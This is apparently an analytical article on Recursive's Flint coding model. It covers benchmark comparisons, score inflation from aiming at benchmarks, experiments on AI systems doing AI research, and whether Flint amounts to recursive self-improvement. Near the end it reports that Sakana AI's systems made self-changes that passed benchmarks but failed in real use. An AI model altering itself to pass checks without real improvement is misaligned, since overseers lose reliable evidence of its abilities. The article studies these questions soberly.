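According to 杨's summary of Recursive's charts, Flint beat rivals such as Laguna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 on almost every test, and beat dense models such as Qwen 3.8 and Google's Gemma 4 on some.

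杨 doesn't mention Ornith-1.5-35B, a mixture of experts that had come out two months before Flint. It activates 3 billion parameters per token, so it belongs to the class that Recursive says Flint leads. Ornith (2026) published scores for this model, its smaller sibling and two dense rivals on two of the benchmarks that Recursive used:

| Model | Design | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Verified | Who reported the scores |
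|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint 1.1 | Mixture of experts, 40 billion | 64.5% | 76.6% | Recursive |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | Mixture of experts, 35 billion | 68.5% | 79.0% | Ornith |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Dense | 51.7% | 76.0% | Ornith |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 43.4% | 52.0% | Ornith |
| Ornith-1.5-9B | Dense | 47.0% | 70.6% | Ornith |

Ornith's model is ahead of Flint 1.1 on both tests. Recursive says version 1.1 is better at agentic coding than the October release, so the original Flint was presumably further behind. If the two companies' figures are comparable, Recursive's claim to lead the class was wrong on two of the three benchmarks it named.

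The scores for Flint and Ornith's model may not be comparable. Ornith trained its models to write their own scaffolds, meaning the instructions and tools for each task, so they might do worse in a plain harness like mini-swe-agent. The two companies may also have set different time limits. The gap on SWE-Bench Verified is only 12 tasks out of 500. Both models have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could check by running them in the same harness.

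Flint 1.1's results against dense models are mixed. It is far ahead of Gemma 4 31B on both tests. It is level with Meta's Muse Glimmer on SWE-Bench Verified and well ahead of it on Terminal-Bench. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B looks stronger than any of them at terminal work. 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), a Chinese news report on its release, gives it a score of 73.0 on an agentic terminal coding test but doesn't name the test. If it was Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen is 8.5 points ahead of Flint 1.1, and the word "rivals" overstates Flint's position.

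### What 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2 means

Flint's score of 89.7% seems to put it far ahead of models tested on Scale's original SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 led an early leaderboard for that benchmark with 43.7%. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a laptop, had reached 61.7%, still 28 points below Flint.

Much of the difference may come from the test. In July OpenAI audited the original benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A task is broken if, for example, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the task never mentions, because even a good programmer would fail it.

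Comparing scores between the two versions is of little use. If version 2 is roughly the original with the broken tasks removed, and 30 in every 100 original tasks were impossible, then a model that solved 62 of the 100 had solved 62 of the 70 sound ones, or about 88%. Qwen3.8-27B would then score about 88% on version 2, and Flint's lead would almost vanish. This estimate is rough because some faulty tasks may accept wrong answers and version 2 may differ in other ways.

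OpenAI, which created SWE-Bench Verified, stopped using it in February. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but less than five months later its own audit found faults in that benchmark too.

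### How aiming at a score can raise it

Flint's scores on Recursive's "target benchmarks" may overstate its skill, because searching for a higher score can produce one without producing a better model, even if nobody cheats.

Part of the effect is luck. Suppose an automated system tries 100 equally good training recipes, each producing a model that can solve 60% of the bugs it might meet in real work. On a benchmark of 500 bugs, chance moves each model's score by about 2 points in either direction, so the best of the 100 would typically score about 65%. The system would pick that recipe and report a gain of 5 points, but the model would still solve only 60% of its users' bugs. Repeating the test on the same 500 bugs removes only some of the luck, because a recipe may happen to suit those particular bugs. On a fresh set of bugs, the model would typically score close to 60%.

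Training data can have a similar effect. If adding examples from one web framework raises the score, the system will add more of them, and the model will get better at that framework. The improvement is real, but the score then overstates how well the model handles everything else. Both effects grow with the number of recipes a system can try, so they matter more for automated research than for a team that tries ten recipes by hand.

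Recursive hasn't said how it used its target benchmarks during development. It may have used separate tests to choose its training recipes and saved the published benchmarks for the end, which would avoid most of the score inflation that comes from tuning a model to its benchmarks.

Results from much larger models show how far an old public test can diverge from a newer one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which presents a coding model from the company behind the coding agent Devin, lists scores on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the later Terminal-Bench 4:

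| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-2 comes first on the older test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the top four models are within 5 points of each other. On the newer test, GPT-6 Astra scores more than twice as high as SWE-2, so models with similar scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 can have very different abilities. This doesn't prove that anyone trained for the older test, because the newer tasks are harder. Flint 1.1 scored 17 points below SWE-1.7 on the older test, so it would probably solve very few tasks on the newer one.

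The testing company Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern when it rebuilt its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It based 60% of the October version on private tests or on questions with unpublished answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tasks may explain some of that growth, but it is a reason to be careful with any open model's scores on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists two of Recursive's six benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, under "Legacy Evaluations". Artificial Analysis had adopted Terminal-Bench 2.1 only in June, when it described the benchmark's tasks as harder and more realistic than those they replaced (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

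### Tests by outsiders

SvelteBench is a public test of how well models write components for Svelte, a toolkit for building web pages. It includes Flint in its 4-bit version, running on a local machine through the program Ollama, alongside compressed versions of two dense models:

| Model | Score | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 92.2% | 27.6 | 1,726 | about 1 minute |
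| Qwen3.6 27B | 93.3% | 9.1 | 5,175 | about 9½ minutes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.3% | 3.6 | 603 | just under 3 minutes |

Nearly all the scores on this leaderboard are multiples of one-ninetieth, which suggests that most models made 90 attempts. If so, Flint passed 83 and the two dense models passed 84 each. The three are practically tied, but Flint finished much sooner. This supports Recursive's main selling point, that Flint codes about as well as dense models of similar size but takes less time. All the speeds are far below Recursive's figures, so the test machine was probably slower than the ones Recursive used.

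SvelteBench is too easy to show much more about Flint. Thirty-one models have perfect scores, and Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in October, passed only one more attempt than Flint. That small gap doesn't show that Flint is nearly as good as Claude. Laguna XS.2, a model from the family that 杨 says Flint beat, got 95.6% through a hosted service.

Qwen3.8-27B has stronger support from outside tests. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index after its release in August, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* ranks it first among 135 open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, a group with a median score of 9. Without a Flint score on the same version of the index, this result can't establish which of the two models is better. The score also isn't comparable with results from the October version, on which the best open model of any size scored 46.

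Qwen wrote 160 million tokens to earn its high score on the index, against a median of 43 million for comparable models. Writing so many tokens makes it slow to use on a laptop. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) reports that the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, writing 22,276 tokens of reasoning and then a drawing of 3,223 tokens. At the speed Recursive advertises, Flint could write that many tokens in a little over three minutes. Willison used Qwen's default reasoning effort, which is the highest of three settings and can be lowered.

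Someone might reasonably use Flint for many small edits and Qwen3.8-27B for a hard bug that it can work on over lunch. Qwen can also read images, such as a screenshot of a broken page, while Flint takes only text.

### Long projects and the need for guidance

Recursive warns that Flint "may need more guidance" than large closed models, but benchmarks made up of separate bug fixes give little idea of how much more. A user who builds a whole product with an agent asks for one feature after another, and a mistake in an early feature can break a later one.

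*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested nine models on this kind of work for the software company Replit. The models built 17 web products through 241 feature requests. Another AI agent then tested the finished products in a browser, following 544 test plans, and a product counted as working only if it passed every plan. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product at most 65% of the time. None of the open-weight models delivered a fully working product.

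The strict rule explains much of the drop. Each product had 32 test plans on average. If a model has a 98% chance of passing each plan, and failures are independent, it has about a 52% chance (0.98³²) of passing all 32. At 90% per plan, the chance of passing all 32 falls to about 3%. A model can therefore score nearly as well as another on single tasks and be far worse at finishing a product.

The same arithmetic supports Recursive's advice to give Flint complex work in small pieces. A programmer who checks Flint's work after each feature can fix mistakes before they accumulate or later code depends on them. But checking takes the programmer's time, which should count against the savings from a free model.

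### Flint 1.1

Recursive released Flint 1.1 in early December, about six weeks after the original, to fix two faults. Flint sometimes reasoned for too long, and it sometimes produced malformed tool calls, which are the structured requests a model writes to have the harness open a file or run a command. Recursive kept the pretrained base, the model as it stood after training on its main body of text and code, and replaced the later training.

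SWE-Bench Pro v2 is the only coding test with scores available for both versions, and the score rose only slightly, from 89.7% to 91.5%. According to Local Model Watch, Recursive also reported 96.2% on IFEval and added two benchmarks to the original six. Flint 1.1 scored 66.8% on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools, and 66.6% on WideSearch, which tests gathering facts from the web. Recursive left out 93 of the 500 MCP-Atlas tasks because it considered them broken, so that result isn't directly comparable with scores on the full set.

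The bigger change was in how well Flint works with different harnesses. Recursive ran 200 tasks once in each of six set-ups: Pi, Claude Code, Cline, Codex and two versions of mini-swe-agent, one with the normal names for the parts of a tool call and one with new names. A model that had only memorized the usual format would have trouble with the new names.

Flint 1.1 solved between 91.0% and 93.5% of the tasks in each set-up, or 182 to 187 out of 200. It would be a mistake to pick a harness on the basis of those five tasks. The usual formula for the sampling error of a share p measured on n tasks gives:

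√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) ≈ 0.019

Each score could easily be about 2 points too high or too low by chance. If the six harnesses were equally good and each was tested on a separate sample of 200 tasks, chance alone would typically put the best and worst scores nearly 5 points apart. The actual gap was 2.5 points. It may be smaller because all six were tested on the same tasks, so none had an easier set.

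The improvement over the original Flint is too large to be chance. Average scores across the six set-ups rose from 81.6% to 92.0%, so failures fell by more than half. On SWE-Bench Pro v2, where Recursive used mini-swe-agent, failures fell by only about a sixth. This suggests that much of the original's weakness was in working with harnesses other than mini-swe-agent. Someone who saw the headline score of 89.7% in October and ran Flint in Claude Code or Cline may have been disappointed.

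It is less clear how Flint 1.1 would do in a seventh harness. If Recursive trained it in the same six harnesses, the result partly reflects that training. The renamed version of mini-swe-agent is some protection against this, but a harness Recursive had never used would be a better test.

Tool calls that the harness couldn't execute made up at most 0.4% of the total in any set-up, which is low enough for ordinary use. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls in a session would have about an 18% chance of at least one such error. At the 0.1% average that Recursive reports, the chance would be about 5%. Most harnesses return an error message, so the model can usually try again.

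Version 1.1's score also drops less when the model is compressed. In a simulation of 4-bit rounding, its average fell by 1.2 points, to 90.8%, while the original's fell by 3.4, to 78.2%. Most laptop owners will run a compressed version, so for them the update raises the average on this test by more than 12 points. The simulation used Nvidia's NVFP4 format, so people who run the llama.cpp files may see a different loss.

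Recursive warns that Flint 1.1 can still reason for so long on hard tasks that it runs out of output tokens before finishing its answer. The company recommends allowing at least 32,768 tokens, including reasoning, for difficult problems. At 131 tokens per second, a reply of that length takes just over four minutes.

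## Experiments on other AI systems that do AI research

Flint's coding scores measure how good the model is, but not how much the Eureka Machine contributed to it. Tests of other AI systems on similar work in 2026 provide a partial check on Recursive's account, which would be hard to believe if none of those systems could improve a training method or write faster code. Several groups have run such tests, with very different results. AI systems outperformed experts in some tests, but in another they achieved less than a tenth of the progress that people had made in five months.

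### Contests with a clear score

In August Prime Intellect published the results of 153 runs in which 18 models worked alone on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun. This version measures how many training steps it takes to bring a small model's error down to 3.28. Faster kernels don't reduce that number, though they help in the contest Recursive entered in June, which measures time. The model and its data are also fixed, so nearly all the gains have to come from the optimizer and its settings.

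In each run, the model got a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, a rulebook and an instruction to keep beating its best result without asking for help. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the latest human records. For an improvement to count, a model had to train its recipe eight times from starting points it couldn't change. The average error had to be far enough below 3.28 that luck alone would produce such a result only about once in a thousand attempts.

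The starting recipe took 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which the contest had not yet accepted, took 2,600, a gap of 690. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 564 of the 690, or 81.7%. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists every model's best run, including these:

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed | Result after 24 hours | Experiments | Days |
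|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 185 | 1.1 |

The ranking is less certain than it looks because the runs lasted for different lengths of time. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model at that point. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one, so the scores reflect what a model can do when a run goes well. The number of experiments alone doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap.

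Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, but the best models were more careful with the evidence. Opus 5 retested a setting after the rest of the recipe had changed and got a new record from it. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful method because of bugs in its own code.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. In an earlier round of experiments, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Flint's architecture, which combines public components in a slightly different way, looks like the work of a system with the same strengths.

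AI has done worse in other contests. According to Prime Intellect, agents in Intology's NanoGPT-Bench achieved less than 10% of the progress that humans made in five months. The agents had about 2.7 days on one machine, less than a third of the time Fable 5 had.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has used the ordinary Speedrun to compare the cost of human and AI progress. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, according to The Decoder. At that price, the 2.8% that the Eureka Machine gained in June would have cost people about $7,000. The figure may be higher, since later improvements are usually harder to find. METR (2026) also warns that AI contributions to such contests are more likely to be reported when they succeed. A few published records are hard to interpret without knowing how many other contests a company's system tried.

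Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the most lopsided result. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so the result is not a reason to expect real training to become 52 times as fast. It still makes it easy to believe that an AI system wrote Flint's kernels.

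### Choosing experiments well

An agent that runs 800 experiments can succeed through persistence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure judgement separately by dividing the work between two AI agents. The Researcher describes an experiment in words and draws conclusions from the result, while the Coder writes the program, runs it and reports back. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so any difference in results had to come mainly from the Researcher's choices.

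The test has eight tasks, which the developers keep secret so that models can't learn the answers. They include choosing the text for a model's main training, carrying out that training, and fine-tuning an existing model. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks through the same Coder and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the better attempt became the standard for the models:

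compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about $280 per attempt against $9,100 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and the results varied widely between them. Opus 5.5 probably chooses experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts, but it's unclear by how much.

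The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both can be true because a model that matches the expert after ten hours instead of 20 doubles its multiplier even if it makes no progress in the remaining 30. AI systems have mostly become faster at reaching a good result, and have improved less at going beyond it. The added speed would help a small company finish a competitive model in four months, but wouldn't necessarily make the model better than its rivals.

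Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. An AI model with access to the research literature sorted them into four classes: tuned versions of known recipes, combinations of known parts, recipes with a modified part, and recipes with an invented part. None of the submissions had an invented part, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human submissions were 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified, so the experts hadn't invented anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, and the test is weak evidence that people are better at inventing than the models.

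The experts did handle chance better. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random start. The best models in Prime Intellect's contest were more careful, perhaps because the rulebook covered this variation and required eight runs. The Eureka Machine routinely repeats its runs, so Recursive may have avoided this weakness by building repetition into the system.

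Opus 5.5 is too recent to have done most of the work on Flint. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model on 22 September, a month before Flint came out. Prime Intellect had already tested Opus 4.8 in August. That model had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, slightly below the best experts. If the Eureka Machine relied on a public model during the summer, it probably chose experiments about as well as a good human researcher, and far more cheaply.

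### From small trials to a full model

TasteVal's task of training a language model is closer to building Flint than any other task in these tests, but it allows only 40 hours on one chip.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so:

tokens ≈ total operations / (6 × active parameters)

If the chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, it performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ in 40 hours. That is enough to train a model with Flint's 2.5 billion active parameters on about 3.8 billion tokens, but only if the Researcher spends the whole budget on one run. Developers usually train models of Flint's class on trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as many.

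In a safety project, Anthropic studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers found methods that closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed all the experiments. As is common with small trials, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

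A system can reduce this risk by predicting results well, and Recursive relied on a projection when it chose Flint's design. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same attempts. Current models are about halfway between a naive forecaster, which assumes the next score will equal the last one, and the best possible forecaster, which would be wrong only by the amount that scores vary by chance. Their predictions are good enough to help decide which experiments to skip, but a company would be unwise to commit to an expensive training run on those predictions alone.

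### Work without a clear score

Researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. In a second version of four TasteVal tasks, the Researcher knew that a hidden test existed but couldn't see its scores or how it worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain both drops. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

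The models nearly always built their own test. Opus 5 often made one from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score badly. Recursive's team would have faced a similar problem with Flint, since no benchmark measures exactly what programmers want from a coding agent. A system that optimizes for a poor substitute can keep raising its score without making the agent better.

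Anthropic tracks how well Claude does on coding problems where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of them, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session, partly by whether the engineer had to correct the work, so the figure could miss faults that nobody noticed at the time.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement using its own research. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. An AI adviser could therefore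 help researchers when they are stuck but get in their way when they aren't. The company says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

### What AI adds to a whole company

Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, has published more than Recursive about how much AI affects its work. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

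People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, citing the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

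Anthropic had the right to remove confidential details from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis. Even so, METR saw far more of Anthropic's research than anyone outside Recursive is known to have seen of the work on Flint. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

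The gains get smaller closer to the final product, from eight times as much code to perhaps four times as much output per person and twice the rate of improvement in the models. These figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern makes sense, because writing code faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner, and people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

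METR's estimate also allows a crude guess at how much time the Eureka Machine saved. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's pace without it would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If Recursive gained as much, the same team would have needed a little over six months for Flint instead of four. The Eureka Machine would then have saved only a couple of months, even if it helped with every stage of the project. The true figure could be quite different, since Anthropic is a much larger company and METR measured its general progress, not the time it took to build one model.

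### Why the results differ so much

Suppose an AI system proposes ideas for improving a model, and 5% of them work. If it can test 100 ideas, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If the same system can test only two, the chance is about 10%, even though its ideas are just as good.

Fable 5 ran 811 experiments in 8.7 days, about one every 15 minutes. If a full-size training run takes two weeks, only eight fit into four months, and few companies would pay for that many. With so few tests, someone has to recognize the good ideas in advance. TasteVal shows that models have become much better at this, but they still predict results imperfectly. When the score is hidden, as in the second version of the TasteVal tasks, a system also depends on a test it made itself, which may reject its good ideas.

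The people compared with AI also worked under different conditions in each study. TasteVal's experts worked on a new problem after at most 16 hours of reading about the field. Intology compared agents that had 2.7 days with five months of work by contestants who could build on one another's records. A model could well beat the first group and fall short of the second.

Flint required some work with quick, clear scores and some without them:

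| Part of the work | Time to get a useful score | Closest outside evidence | What an AI system could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Seconds | Anthropic's speed test | Nearly all of the work |
| Quantization | Minutes to hours | Prime Intellect's contest, which is similar but not the same | Most of the search for a method |
| Optimizer | About 15 minutes on a small model, far longer at full size | Prime Intellect's contest | Tune and combine known methods |
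| Infrastructure | Minutes to hours for most faults | Anthropic's account of a crash | Find and repair many faults |
| Architecture | Seconds for speed, days for coding skill | TasteVal's prediction test | Vary a given design and help forecast the results |
| Training recipe | Days or weeks | TasteVal's tasks on training and fine-tuning | Carry out and adapt published recipes |
| Data | Days or weeks | TasteVal's data task | Propose good mixtures that need larger trials |
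| Goals and the decision to train | No agreed score | Anthropic's test of next steps in research | Advise the people who decide |

The times are rough estimates, and a stage can move up or down the scale. For example, many infrastructure faults have a clear test, which is whether the job runs again, even though fixing them sounds like work for experienced engineers. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a repair in about two hours, when this work would normally take two or three days. A fault that slowly makes a model worse without stopping the run would be much harder to fix, since engineers would have no clear sign of when to start looking.

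Recursive gives the most detail about kernels and quantization, where other AI systems also do well, so its account of those stages is believable even if the Eureka Machine is no better than its rivals. The outside evidence also makes it plausible that the Eureka Machine helped with the training data, but can't show how much. TasteVal includes a task on choosing training text, and recent models did well on the benchmark as a whole, but that task needs only one chip. Flint's data had to work in a 40-billion-parameter model, and even a system with excellent ideas could have tested only a few of them near that size before October.

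## Whether Flint counts as recursive self-improvement

For a process to be recursive self-improvement, some of the benefit has to return to whatever did the work. A robot on an assembly line may do most of the work on every car, but building cars doesn't make it a better robot. Likewise, even if the Eureka Machine did most of the work on Flint, that alone wouldn't make the project recursive self-improvement.

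### Good's argument and newer definitions

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far surpass every person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes, he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Part of the argument follows from the definition alone. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine that designs better than people should be able to design one at least as good as itself. The explosion also requires assuming that each machine can improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

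Today's AI surpasses people at some intellectual tasks and not others, so Good's argument doesn't apply to it directly. Newer definitions of recursive self-improvement require only that AI can do AI research. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Huang, who writes a technical newsletter, points out that Anthropic also says this hasn't happened and isn't certain to. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announces its new lab for recursive self-improvement, puts the turning point at the stage where AI agents write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they are built on.

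Sam Altman set a much lower bar in 2025. He wrote that scientists were already reporting two or three times their earlier productivity and described AI's help with research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to Fortune (2025). He granted that this wasn't the same as an AI system updating its own code without human involvement.

These definitions draw on four conditions:

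1. An AI system does the research.
2. The result improves the system that did the research.
3. The improved system carries out another round.
4. Later rounds gain more than earlier ones, or come faster.

Altman's version requires only that AI help with the research, while Anthropic's requires the AI to work alone and produce its own successor. Good's intelligence explosion requires every condition on the list. A process that met all of them except growing gains would still be recursive, but it might stop improving after a few rounds.

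### How far the AI did the research

The Eureka Machine chose and ran experiments for Flint, but people set the goal, and Recursive's account doesn't specify who approved the full training run. On that evidence, an AI did part of the research.

Before Flint came out, a researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. With today's models, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Flint fails this test because its goal came from people. The test may be too strict, though, since a chemist at a drug company also gets a goal from an employer, and the chemistry is still the chemist's work.

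Yang's other objection, that AI is still poor at judging its own results and so people have to check them, is harder to answer. Salvaggio describes supporting evidence from an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they kept going with approaches that were obviously failing. This weakness matters little for kernels, which get a score within seconds, and much more for training data.

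### Whether Flint improved the Eureka Machine

In January Socher said AI could automate the scientific method "if you can close that loop in a correct way", according to Axios. Closing the loop means feeding the results of the research back into the system that does the research. In a closed loop, the Eureka Machine of summer 2026 would be used to build a better version of itself, which would then be used to build the next. In the Flint project, it was used to build a different kind of system, a model for other people to use.

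Socher himself said in July that using such a system to improve some other small AI was "not actual RSI". Flint is larger than the models in the June tests, but it is still small by current standards, and it is a separate AI from the system used to build it.

Some benefit could still have returned to the Eureka Machine indirectly. Salvaggio argues that people who talk about self-improvement have to specify what the "self" is, and that the answer depends on where they draw the system's boundaries. The Eureka Machine has several parts, and the Flint project was more likely to help some of them than others:

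| Part of the Eureka Machine | What could improve it | How plausible this is |
|---|---|---|
| The language model that plans experiments | Flint | Unlikely, since Flint needs guidance on complex tasks |
| The language model that writes the code | Flint, for small edits | Possible, with a modest benefit |
| The software that runs experiments | Training software and optimizers from the project | Quite likely, but Recursive gives no details |
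| The store of earlier findings | Lessons about what worked on Flint | Very likely |
| The programs that run its language models | Flint's kernels | Unlikely, since they are for laptop hardware and the system runs in Amazon's data centres |

Recursive gives no example of any of these in its account of building Flint. It credits the system with discoveries that helped the team, and doesn't mention the system changing its own code. GV had described a more recursive plan in May, in which Recursive's AI would identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own codebase.

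If Recursive did use Flint to write code for experiments, the time saved would depend on how long each experiment took to train. In the June contest to train a language model in five minutes, a coding model might have needed another two minutes to write each change. A model twice as fast would cut the cycle from seven minutes to six, so the system could run about 17% more experiments in a day. If training took a day, the saving would be too small to notice.

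A high score wouldn't guarantee even that benefit. Sakana AI reports that its systems have made changes to themselves that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use. The October version of Flint did noticeably worse outside the harness used for its headline score, so a research system that adopted it because of that score might have become less reliable.

The lessons from the project are a better candidate for recursive self-improvement. The Eureka Machine keeps useful findings from earlier experiments, so it can probably avoid some of the mistakes it made on Flint when it next searches for a model design. This matters, since human science has advanced largely by accumulating knowledge, but every laboratory that keeps good notes improves in the same way. Treating the whole company as the "self" also includes too much. A chip maker designs its next processor on computers that contain its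 earlier ones, and few people would call that recursive self-improvement.

One step in building Flint, the distillation after compression, involved a model training on its own work. But this step trained the compressed model to imitate the uncompressed one, so the best realistic outcome was to match a model Recursive already had.

OpenAI may have a more direct loop. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in July to roughly $600 in late August. His best guess is that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was using its newest model to help build the next one before the public had access to it. Higher spending doesn't prove faster research, but there is no comparable sign that Recursive uses Flint internally.

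### Flint 1.1 and the missing second round

In a recursive process, the researcher's own abilities have to improve between rounds. Jason Bennett, who runs Amazon's work with startups, said in Amazon's press release on its agreement with Recursive that "every research loop generates the next experiment". This describes the Eureka Machine, but also a chemist who uses each result to plan the next test and still has the same brain and equipment after a thousand tests.

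Flint 1.1, the December update, would count as a second round of self-improvement if Flint had helped to make it, or if the Eureka Machine had made it after improving through its work on Flint. The known changes don't show that either happened. They are the sort of fixes any developer might make after a first release.

The gap of only six weeks between the releases also does not show that the process is speeding up, because the update reused the result of the longest stage of training. A fair comparison would need another model built from scratch.

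Recursive plans a larger loop, starting with Flint, in which each new model improves the research process. According to the conference's summary, Socher ended his July talk on the same idea and wants to use the loop on the machinery of AI research itself. The next model will be the first chance to see whether this happens.

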